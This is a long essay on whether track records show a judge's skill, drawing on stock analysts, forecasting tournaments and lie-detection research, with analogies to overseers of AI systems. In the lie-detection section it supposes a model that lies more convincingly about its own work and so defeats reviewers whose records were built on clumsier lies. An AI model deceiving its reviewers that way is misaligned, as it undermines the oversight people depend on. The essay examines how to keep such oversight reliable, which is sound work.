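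Analysts keep only a small part of their lead from one year to the next. In Chan and colleagues' data, the correlation between an analyst's scores in successive years averaged 0.079. It was statistically significant in 15 of 18 years, more often than studies of funds usually find, but mainly because there were so many analysts. The top tenth in a given year averaged 95 on the 100-point scale and 51.9 the next year, when 50 was average, so they kept about 4% of their lead. When Chan and colleagues sorted analysts by up to three years of results, the median error was 12.7 cents for the best quarter of analysts and 20.1 cents for the worst. The following year, the same groups had median errors of 14.5 and 14.9 cents.

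The quarter-by-quarter figures need some care, because many analysts leave. Among those in the top quarter who were still forecasting a year later, 27.5% were in the top quarter again. Among those in the bottom quarter, 30% were in the bottom quarter again. Chance would give about 23% in each case, since newcomers took a disproportionate share of the places at both extremes. Bad records therefore lasted at least as well as good ones here, contrary to what Sinha and colleagues found. (Chan and colleagues' own figure for the top quarter is 21%, but it counts analysts who left as not repeating.)

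If true accuracy never changed, the correlation of 0.079 would be the reliability ratio of a one-year record. An analyst would then need about 12 years of forecasts to reach a ratio of one half. That is far less than the 70 years a typical fund would need, but three times the median analyst's career.

However, analysts' accuracy probably changes over time. If skill were constant, the average of three years' scores should have a correlation of about 0.13 with the next year's score, because averaging removes some of the luck, but the actual correlation was 0.090. The comparison isn't exact, because analysts with records long enough for this test may differ from the rest, but Sinha and colleagues also found the strongest persistence when they used only one year of past results. Old results may be of little use for predicting the accuracy of an analyst who has since taken on new companies.

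Past accuracy predicts a stock analyst's future accuracy about as well as the obvious alternatives do. *How Important Is Past Analyst Forecast Accuracy?* (Brown, 2001) used data from 1986 to 1998 to compare two ways of predicting analysts' accuracy. One used past accuracy and the age of the forecast. The other replaced past accuracy with the analyst's general experience, experience with the company, number of companies covered, number of industries covered, and brokerage size. The two methods did equally well.

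In Chan and colleagues' data on individual companies, past accuracy explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the next year's scores. Adding the age of the forecast raised this to 1.7%, so when an analyst made a forecast mattered more than how accurate that analyst had been. A company comparing code reviewers should also make sure they had the same information, because a reviewer that sees test results may outscore a more skilled one that sees only the code.

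### Skill at picking stocks

Recommendations are a harder test, since they earn money only if the market has not already priced in what the analyst knows. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2004), in *Do Security Analysts Exhibit Persistent Differences in Stock Picking Ability?*, found that analysts whose past recommendations had earned the most continued to outperform, while those whose recommendations had earned the least continued to lag. Prices moved more when the better analysts changed their recommendations, but not by enough, and kept drifting in the same direction for up to three months.

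Kellogg Insight's *Bucks Not a Matter of Luck* (2007) reports that investors who took three days to act on the top analysts' advice earned no excess return after allowing for risk and trading costs. The study it describes covered 4,923 analysts, with data from 1985 to 1999. Other investors responded to the analysts' real skill and removed most of the gain, a milder version of what Berk and Green described for funds.

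In *How Skilled Are Security Analysts?*, Crane and Crotty likewise conclude that most analysts have some skill at recommending stocks. They model the population as a mixture of groups with different levels of skill, and find that recommendation changes by both the better and the worse group earn positive abnormal returns on average. All analysts can make profitable use of news, but the better group also produces new information.

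It is less clear whether analysts who forecast earnings accurately also pick stocks well, even though the same person does both jobs for the same companies. *Do Accurate Earnings Forecasts Facilitate Superior Investment Recommendations?* (2003) found that better forecasters also made significantly more profitable recommendations. However, Hall and Tacon found in 2010 that analysts with accurate past forecasts did not make more profitable recommendations later. An overseer's record at one task is therefore uncertain evidence about its ability at another, even when the two seem closely related.

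### Reputation as a signal

Investors often rely on an analyst's reputation rather than a score. Each October the magazine *Institutional Investor* names its All-American analysts, whom professional investors choose in a poll. About 3,500 people at 600 firms took part in 2002. Winners earn much more than other analysts, and rival banks try to hire them.

Voters in the poll usually rank earnings forecasts and stock picking near the bottom of a dozen criteria and responsiveness to clients high, as Fang and Yasuda (2013) note in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*. Stickel (1992), in *Reputation and Performance among Security Analysts*, nevertheless found that winners were more accurate than other analysts when forecasts were matched by company and date. Fang and Yasuda (2005), in *Analyst Reputation, Conflict of Interest, and Forecast Accuracy*, measured errors between 1983 and 2002 as a percentage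 of book value per share (the company's net worth per share in its own accounts). All-Americans missed by 4.19% on average and other analysts by 4.59%. About half of that gap arose because All-Americans covered larger and less volatile companies, and the other half remained after adjusting for such differences.

Chan and colleagues compared the stars' forecasts before and after the poll with those of other analysts covering the same companies. In the year before the one that voters were judging, stars averaged 54.5 points and the others 50.8. In the year after, stars averaged 53.1 and the others 50.3. The stars still led on points, but their median error in that later year was no smaller, at 16.8 cents compared with 16.6 cents for the others.

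The poll identified good forecasters better than one year's accuracy did. Stars led their peers by 2.8 points the next year, while the top tenth by accuracy led the average by only 1.9. When Chan and colleagues adjusted for each analyst's longer record, employer and experience, the stars scored 2.6 points higher than other analysts the next year, and the top tenth scored 1.5 points lower. One likely reason is that luck greatly affects a single year's accuracy, whereas the voters had read the analysts' reports and talked to them. Examining how an overseer reaches its verdicts may similarly reveal things that a short record of right and wrong answers would not.

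The star title might itself improve analysts' results. Fang and Yasuda's later paper tests this possibility, along with luck, using recommendations from 1994 to 2009. If stars had won the title by luck, their advantage should disappear after the election. If the title gave them influence, prices should jump when they issued recommendations and then fall back. If it gave them better access to company managers, their advantage should start with the election and shrink after 2000, when Regulation Fair Disclosure barred companies from privately giving analysts important information.

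The stars' lead was nearly the same before and after election, did not reverse, and persisted under the new rule. Fang and Yasuda conclude that skill explains at least part of it. For investors who heard the advice early, the lead was worth up to 0.6% a month. Others could gain only about 0.3% a month, and only from the buy recommendations of the top-ranked stars. In 2009, however, Emery and Li used a measure that penalises volatile returns and found that the lead did not last after the election. They called the rankings largely popularity contests.

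### Conflicts of interest

Investment banks earn fees by underwriting, or selling companies' new shares to investors. An analyst at such a bank can help it win this business by publishing flattering forecasts. The temptation is strongest when many companies are holding initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public, and at the banks that handle most IPOs.

Fang and Yasuda's 2005 paper compares analysts at ten leading underwriters with analysts elsewhere. Among analysts without the All-American title, those at the leading banks were usually more accurate, but in years with many IPOs their accuracy fell relative to that of their counterparts at other firms. All-Americans at the leading banks showed no such decline, and their lead over untitled colleagues grew. The two effects offset each other in the full sample, so an average over all analysts at these banks would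 have hidden the decline among the untitled ones.

A conflict of interest is a more likely cause than banks hiring weaker analysts to cope with the extra work. Fang and Yasuda found that newcomers made up about a fifth of the untitled group every year, with no increase during booms, and were at least as accurate as the analysts already there.

Fang and Yasuda argue that stars resisted the pressure because they had a reputation to lose. That is plausible, but the analysts who win such titles may also already be more careful or more honest, and we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Reputation also did not restrain every star. Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney had both been All-Americans before they paid multimillion-dollar fines in 2003 and accepted lifetime bans from the industry. A reputation restrains people only while they value it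 more than what they could gain by damaging it. The study also covers only earnings forecasts, where errors soon become public, and stars may have been less careful with recommendations.

The untitled analysts at leading banks earned their better record mostly in ordinary years, and that record was least reliable when their employers had the most to gain. An overseer's record should therefore show separately how the overseer performed when someone wanted a particular verdict.

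Independence did not guarantee accuracy either. Chan and colleagues studied six research firms with no investment banking business. On a scale from 0 for the least accurate firm to 100 for the most accurate, these firms averaged 40, while the three largest brokerages averaged 69. The sample of independent firms was small, and they probably had less money and poorer access to company managers.

Employers also influence which analysts rise. Hong and Kubik tracked about 12,000 analysts' moves into and out of the ten most prestigious brokerages between 1983 and 2000. The least accurate tenth of analysts at those ten firms were about 62% more likely than others to move down. But at a given level of accuracy, the most optimistic tenth of analysts at other firms were 90% more likely to move up, raising their annual chance from about 3% to about 5%. Accuracy did less to protect analysts from demotion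 when their own firm had underwritten the stocks they covered. It also counted for less after 1995, during the technology boom.

Hong and Kubik suggest that brokerages value optimistic analysts because they help promote stocks. A job at a famous firm therefore reflected both accuracy and willingness to please. Similarly, a company would select for leniency if it chose among equally accurate LLM judges by how seldom they delayed a product.

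### Consistency as a managed signal

An analyst's forecasts can be more useful when their errors are consistent than when they are small. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* (Hilary and Hsu, 2013) compares an analyst who is always three cents too low with another who is two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. The second analyst's errors are smaller, but an investor who has noticed the first analyst's pattern can add three cents and get the exact answer. The investor can't correct the second analyst's forecasts because the direction of the error is unpredictable.

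Hilary and Hsu therefore measured consistency by how little an analyst's errors varied around their own average. Using quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006, they found that consistent analysts moved stock prices more, and that consistency had roughly two to four times the effect of accuracy. Consistent analysts were also less likely to be demoted and more likely to be named All-Americans.

Analysts can improve their consistency by deliberately forecasting too low. Company managers like to beat forecasts, so they give better access to information to analysts whose forecasts are easy to beat. Such an analyst can then estimate earnings more precisely in private and publish a number a few cents below that estimate. The published forecasts are less accurate but more informative to anyone who can correct for the bias. (Hong and Kubik's optimists were making annual forecasts, which tend to be too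 high, while quarterly forecasts tend to be too low.)

Professional investors apparently can correct for an analyst's consistent errors. Consistency had more effect on prices where these investors held more of the stock, while accuracy had the larger effect where small investors were more important. Analysts adapted to the investors who would judge them, lowering their forecasts more where professionals held more of the stock.

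An LLM judge that always marks essays half a grade too high is similarly easy to correct, and may be more useful than one that is closer on average but erratic. To correct it, someone has to measure the bias by comparing its grades with trustworthy ones, and keep checking that the bias has not changed.

### What happens after a run of successes

Recent success may change how an analyst makes forecasts. Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, studied analysts who had been more accurate than the median over the previous four quarters. These analysts' next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus, the average of other analysts' forecasts. Hilary and Menzly suggest that the analysts credited too much of their success to ability and then relied too heavily on their own judgment.

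Hilary and Hsu found a similar pattern among company managers who forecast their own firm's earnings (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2012). Managers were more likely to make a less accurate forecast after a series of accurate ones. Hilary and Hsu again attribute this to overconfidence, which leads managers to give too much weight to private information and too little to public information.

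Regression to the mean could explain part of this without any psychology. After a run of pure luck, the next forecast would probably be worse than the previous four, but no worse than anyone else's. The possible explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Accuracy of the next forecast, compared with other analysts | Distance from the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| The run was pure luck | Average | No change |
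| The run reflected some lasting skill | Slightly above average | No change |
| The analyst rightly gained confidence | Above average | Further away |
| The analyst became overconfident | Lower than the analyst's skill would allow | Further away |

The combination of bolder and less accurate forecasts fits overconfidence best. The end of a lucky run would not move forecasts away from the consensus, and justified confidence would not make them less accurate. The drop in accuracy alone is weaker evidence. If analysts are compared with their own averages, the quarters outside a good run will look poor simply because the run raises the average.

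Chan and colleagues' results show how luck can produce a similar drop. The most accurate tenth of analysts in their study scored 1.5 points lower the next year than other analysts with similar three-year records. Chan and colleagues attribute this gap to temporary errors unrelated to skill. The most and least accurate groups probably included many analysts who covered only one or two companies, whose averages depended more on luck. The top group's raw score was still slightly above average, so any overconfidence was too weak to cancel its small lead in skill.

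Human reviewers can become overconfident in this way. An LLM judge that does not change and keeps no memory of earlier verdicts cannot become bolder after a run of successes, but the people who rely on it might read too much into the run and check its work less often.

### How investors use analysts' records

Investors need to decide how far to trust a record as it grows. Chen, Francis and Jiang, in *Investor learning about analyst predictive ability*, propose that they start with the same expectation for every new analyst and shrink the analyst's results toward it, as in Kelley's formula. The weight on the results is the reliability ratio, which grows with the length of the record:

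w = kN / (1 + kN)

Here N is the number of past forecasts whose errors are known, and k is the variance of skill divided by the variance of luck in one forecast.

The paper gives an example with three analysts and a starting expectation of 0.10, which can be read as an average error. Analyst A has averaged 0.01 over 500 forecasts, B has averaged 0.01 over two, and C has averaged 0.04 over 100. Investors who looked only at the averages would trust A and B equally. If k is 0.05, the formula gives expected errors of 0.013 for A, 0.092 for B and 0.050 for C, so B deserves less trust than C despite having a better average.

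Chen, Francis and Jiang tested the model on more than 73,000 quarterly forecasts from 1990 to mid-2000. Prices reacted more to an analyst's news when the analyst had a long, accurate record. Accuracy alone also seemed to matter, but its effect disappeared once they included the combination of accuracy and length. Investors as a group therefore did something like shrinkage. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, investors who clung too long to their starting expectations would produce the same pattern, so the test shows that investors adjust the weights in the right direction, but not that they adjust them by the right amount.

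Michaely and colleagues' evidence suggests that investors make too little use of differences in analysts' accuracy. They split the analysts covering each company into two equal halves by the previous year's accuracy. The more accurate half's average forecast was closer to actual earnings than the consensus was, but prices reacted to earnings as if investors had expected the consensus. Trading on the gap between the two forecasts produced abnormal returns on the day of the earnings announcement and the day after. Buying stocks that the more accurate half upgraded and betting against those they downgraded returned 0.9% over the following month, while the other half's recommendation changes did not predict returns.

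This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that the best and worst quarters of analysts differed by less than half a cent a year later. Part of the difference may come from timing, since Michaely and colleagues used each analyst's last forecast before the results, while Chan and colleagues used forecasts made six months before the year ended. Averaging also helps explain it. One analyst's record is a poor predictor of how accurate that analyst's next forecast will be, but averaging over half the group cancels much of the individual luck and leaves the small differences in skill. A company with twenty LLM judges could therefore gain something by relying mainly on the ten with the better records, even if it could not reliably tell which of them was best.

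## Forecasting tournaments and the limits of proven skill

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probabilities of future events and are scored once the outcomes are clear. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, launched a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, beat the other groups in each of the first two years.

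Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project worked. Its forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, who received a small payment that did not depend on their accuracy. There were 2,246 of them in the first year. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for just over three months on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams and gave some of them 45 minutes of training in probabilistic reasoning.

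### The Brier score

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared error for each possible outcome:

Brier score = sum of (probability given − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

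Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 75% likely and reports 75% can expect to score 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. Exaggerating to 90% would score 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't, for an expected score of 0.42, which is worse because lower scores are better.

Better forecasters can still do worse on a single question. One 2011 question was whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. A useful record therefore needs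 many questions. It also needs an adjustment for difficulty, because forecasters chose which questions to answer. The researchers made this adjustment by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question.

### How long accuracy lasted

After the first year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters (60 people) superforecasters, and it repeated the selection each year. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) both cite *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, for these two figures.

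Research papers measure persistence in several other ways and report season-to-season correlations below 0.65. The table combines the book's figure with results collected by Atanasov and Himmelstein.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on two random halves of the questions | 0.75 |
| Accuracy in successive years, according to *Superforecasting* | 0.65 |
| Leaderboard rank, second and third seasons | 0.37 |
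| Leaderboard rank, third and fourth seasons | 0.44 |
| Rank by earnings in prediction markets, second and third seasons | 0.25 |
| Rank by earnings in prediction markets, third and fourth seasons | 0.18 |

The way the leaderboards scored skipped questions may explain part of the gap. Forecasters who skipped a question got their group's average score, which moved people who answered few questions toward the middle. Forecasters' effort may also have changed between seasons. Without knowing exactly how the book's 0.65 was calculated, it is safer to assume a correlation of around 0.4 between seasons.

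That is still about five times the correlation of 0.079 that Chan and colleagues found for stock analysts. A later IARPA tournament gave a similar result. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) split the 188 questions from its 2018 season into those that resolved earlier and later. The 326 forecasters' accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.36 to 0.40, even though they had answered an average of only 14 questions. Intelligence tests helped predict accuracy when records were short, but past accuracy became the better predictor as records grew.

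In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) sorted questions by region, format and how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for much of the variation.

The tournament results are the strongest evidence that an overseer's track record can be worth trusting. The tournament produced long records on clearly defined questions, and the forecasters regularly learned how they had done. One person's accuracy also didn't reduce anyone else's. Traders in the prediction markets, like fund managers, profit at one another's expense, and their rankings were much less stable. However, no one chose events to fool the tournament's forecasters.

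### The effect of elite teams

The project placed its best forecasters, the first 60 superforecasters, in five teams of 12, where they could share research and criticise one another's reasoning. Members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Their lead in the second year could therefore have come partly from working in these teams.

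The table gives average Brier scores for that year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

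Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But frequent updating can't explain their whole lead, since they were already well ahead in the first week.

Two further results suggest that the elite teams mattered. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, regression to the mean should have reduced the superforecasters' lead by about a third, but Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper found no sign that it had shrunk. The 70% retention rate is also surprisingly high. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% would stay there the next year with a correlation of 0.65. Either the elite teams improved their members' accuracy, or the book's definition of keeping one's status was looser, or both.

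The project moved all of the top 60 forecasters into new conditions. Leaving a random half in their old conditions could have separated the effect of skill from that of surroundings. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), one of the project's own papers, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

There is good evidence that differences in forecasting performance persist even without the elite teams. Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people outside those teams who had forecast in both years. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions closed, when forecasters had attempted about 15 each. Over the remaining questions, which took the rest of the two years, the groups' average scores stayed 0.54 apart, more than half a standard deviation.

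Teams and training also contributed to these differences, because many people stayed in the same condition for both years. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with working in a team and 0.17 with training. Together these account for about 12% of the variance (0.30² + 0.17²), so most of the differences between forecasters had other sources.

An AI overseer's surroundings include its instructions, its tools and the time it has for each case. A company that moves its best code reviewer to a cheaper setup with less time per change should not assume that the reviewer's old record still applies.

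### A tournament on existential risk

The Good Judgment Project's questions mostly resolved within a year. The questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, covered much longer periods. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with what happened.

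Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, so past accuracy was about as good a qualification as specialist knowledge. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

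But individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extrapolating the trend.

Experts did better on AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that occurred.

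| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

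Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, but superforecasters did so by more. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

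In both fields, superforecasters had expected less change than experts did. This tendency seems similar to a fund manager's investment style, which helps in one period and hurts in another. Expecting slow change is often right in geopolitics, where many superforecasters earned their records, but it made their forecasts less accurate when AI improved quickly. The four AI results are also closer to one observation than four, since faster general progress would raise all of them. They are a reason to trust experts more on AI progress, but a weak basis for ranking the two groups on anything else.

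### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help settle disagreements about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. When the first questions resolved, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

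The tournament could easily have missed a real relationship between skill and beliefs about risk. Everyone in it had been chosen for skill or expertise, so differences in skill were probably small, and 38 questions are a noisy measure of them. If true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with beliefs about risk, and the accuracy scores had a reliability ratio of 0.3, the measured correlation would be only 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction.

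The questions made skill even harder to detect. Many concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which the Forecasting Research Institute gives as one reason the simple rules did so well. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%. In 19 cases out of 20 it will not happen, and a forecaster who said 1% will score better than one who said 5%. The second forecaster is more accurate and has the better expected score, but only by 0.003 per question, so telling the two apart would take a great many such questions.

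People who disagree about the distant future may agree about the next few years. Karger and colleagues found that participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-term forecasts but not unusually extreme short-term ones. Short-term results can favour one side only where the two sides' short-term forecasts differed.

The results therefore show only that accuracy on these 38 questions did not identify which side of the long-run dispute to believe. Testing whether accurate forecasters also do better on long-run questions requires outcomes that won't exist for decades. Skill could help a great deal on those questions without being correlated with beliefs about risk. If the true risk lay halfway between the two camps, for instance, the best forecasters might cluster around the middle while the worst were spread evenly on both sides. Accuracy and estimated risk would then be uncorrelated,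 even though the accurate forecasters were closer to the truth.

Tetlock's earlier 2005 study of political experts did compare accuracy over different periods. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that its correlation between short-term and long-term performance was 0.53 for calibration, which measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The correlation was 0.44 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Experts who did well in their own specialty also tended to do well outside it, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.31.

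Skill therefore partly carried over to longer-range questions. But Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. At that range, the best forecasters might still be better than their peers but not accurate enough to rely on. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will test whether the people who were most accurate by 2025 are also more accurate eight years out.

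A lack of feedback may change how people reason, as well as how we can score them. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked harder for evidence supporting their existing views when there was less risk of an embarrassing result. A human overseer might be careful when reviewing code whose bugs will surface within weeks, but less careful when judging whether an AI system's long-term plan is safe. The overseer's track record would consist almost entirely of the first kind of case, where they had more reason to be careful.

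## Human judges of lies and of AI answers

Nobody was trying to mislead the forecasters in these tournaments, but in lie-detection experiments about half of the statements judges hear are lies. Each lie is an adversarial case, meaning one that someone produced to make the overseer err.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports on lie-detection experiments, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 16 people each made one statement lasting just under a minute, and about 40 judges, usually students, decided whether each statement was true. The judges had no special training or equipment and had to answer immediately.

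### Average accuracy

The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They did better on truths because they tended to believe people, calling about 56% of all statements true.

If one statement in a hundred were a lie, a judge with these rates would be right in only 1.2% of accusations, compared with 1% for a judge who accused people at random.

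Professionals did no better. In 19 of the studies, people such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors assessed the same statements as novices did. The novices were more accurate by 0.025 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across all the studies, experts averaged 54.5% and everyone else 53.3%, but that gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between the studies. The experts were somewhat more suspicious. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies and found that neither experience nor confidence was significantly related to accuracy.

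Years of practice may teach so little because professionals rarely find out which of their verdicts were wrong. The psychologist Paul Ekman lists poor feedback among the causes of failure at lie detection. Another possible cause is that people look for the wrong signs. In a worldwide survey, most respondents in 51 of 58 countries thought that liars avoid eye contact, though eye contact is unrelated to lying. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested this explanation against the possibility that there are few valid signs to find. Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, summarise the result as showing that the main problem is that liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike. If so, teaching judges better signs would help only a little.

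### Differences between judges

Even with an average of 54%, there could still be a few excellent judges among many poor ones. Bond and DePaulo examined this possibility in a second meta-analysis, which covered 247 samples and estimated the internal consistency of judges' ability at 0.13 (described in Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018, *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*). Internal consistency measures how well people's results on some items of a test predict their results on the rest, and is used to estimate the reliability ratio.

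A judge's score on one set of statements therefore barely predicts their score on the next. Someone who scored 75%, or 21 points above average, would have an estimated true accuracy of 54 + 0.13 × 21 = 56.7%. Even that may be too high, because Wright and colleagues note that the judges' scores varied no more than they would by chance.

Judges differed more consistently in how trusting they were (internal consistency 0.43). Those who caught more lies were no better at recognising truths (correlation −0.09). A record that counted only the lies a judge had caught would therefore mostly measure suspicion. Such a record would be fairly consistent from one test to the next, and an employer could easily mistake suspicion for skill.

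The speakers differed much more than the judges did. Internal consistency was 0.67 for how easily judges could tell whether a speaker was lying and 0.75 for how believable the speaker seemed. Part of this contrast comes from averaging, since a typical speaker faces about 40 judges while a typical judge hears only 16 statements. If those counts also hold for the second meta-analysis, speakers' detectability is still about five times as consistent as judges' ability after the standard correction for test length. However, most speakers made only one statement, so these figures reflect the statement as well as the speaker.

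Law and colleagues thought differences between judges might emerge if they could not understand the words. They asked 126 students in Sydney to assess 12 people speaking German, then gave a similar test to 117 native German speakers. In both groups, the outcome again depended more on the speaker than on the judge.

Some people look honest, and others shifty, whether or not they are lying. Law and colleagues cite a study in which judges did better with honest-looking truth-tellers and shifty-looking liars than with speakers whose manner did not match their honesty. A judge who happens to meet many shifty-looking liars will build up a good record but will do worse with a liar who looks honest.

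The same could happen to people who review an AI system's accounts of its own work. If last year's model lied clumsily, all its reviewers may have good records. A model that lies more convincingly would lower all their hit rates at once, and giving more weight to the reviewer with the best record would not help much. Because a reviewer's record depends partly on how well the model lied, reviewers have to build a new one when the model changes.

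Liars can also improve with practice. Cash and colleagues had students judge 32 statements from each of four speakers, who had made some of their statements once and others three times. Repetition made it harder for the students to tell true statements from false ones when the speakers described an action at length, but not when they gave short denials.

### The dispute over exceptional judges

In 1991, Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan reported that US Secret Service agents detected lies better than chance. In 1999, with Mark Frank, they reported that some law enforcement officers and clinical psychologists also did well. The most accurate judges became known as lie-detection "wizards". Charles Bond and Uysal argued in 2007 that some people would score that well by chance.

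Suppose 1,000 people each judge ten statements, and all of them have a true accuracy of 54%. About 20 will get at least nine right. If those 20 take a second test of ten statements, about two will get at least eight right. Anyone who screens thousands of people this way will find some who pass both tests, even if no one has any special skill. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo point out that group averages near 70% occur mostly in studies with few judgments.

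The best evidence that some people are experts at detecting lies comes from Gary Bond's *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008). Bond showed students and law enforcement staff videos of paroled felons, and identified two correctional officers who were more than 80% accurate. They scored 90% on a second assessment. How strongly this counts against luck depends on how many statements they judged in that assessment. A judge with a true accuracy of 54% would get at least 90% right about once in 50 attempts with ten statements, but less than once in 1,000 with twenty. The officers worked with prisoners, so their skill may not extend to other kinds of liars.

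Charles Bond criticised how Ekman's group had scored and reported its results. In *Scoring and reporting* (2008), Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank replied that he had relied on a "tortured re-interpretation" of a manuscript they had never managed to publish. The statistical argument doesn't depend on who was right. A few exceptional judges may exist, but an employer would need long tests with many different liars to tell them from judges who were just lucky.

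Another objection is that laboratory lies are usually trivial, and that liars give themselves away only when they have something to lose. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) argues that people detect lies better when a mistake would be dangerous and when they don't have to worry about offending the person they accuse. It also argues that people register lies in nonconscious reactions, such as bodily responses, even when their stated verdicts are wrong. Such reactions are of little use to an overseer who has to give a verdict, unless someone finds a way to measure them.

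Bond and DePaulo's data give the objection limited support. In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation, lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when the speaker had a reason to succeed, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across all the studies, however, accuracy was 53.4% with unmotivated speakers and 53.9% with motivated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Motivated speakers seemed less honest whether or not they were lying. High stakes therefore also put honest people at risk, because they may look guilty when they fear they won't be believed. Some researchers have used serious lies, including those of murderers, but Bond and DePaulo found that accuracy for high-stakes lies was still within a few points of 50%.

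Wright and colleagues accept the finding that judges hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, but only for the kinds of experiment run so far. Changing the method has improved accuracy more than changing the judge. Law and colleagues cite work in which analysing the content of statements raised accuracy to 71%. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment where interviewers asked unexpected questions, such as asking people to draw the layout of a place, and 80% of liars and truth-tellers could be correctly classified from their answers.

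### People who check AI answers

Outside the laboratory, people usually discover a lie days or months later, through physical evidence or from someone else. People who review an AI system's answers can often look for evidence too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how much looking for evidence helps, using models that were sometimes mistaken but were not instructed to deceive.

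In an influential 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggested that untrained people could supervise a system that knew more than they did.

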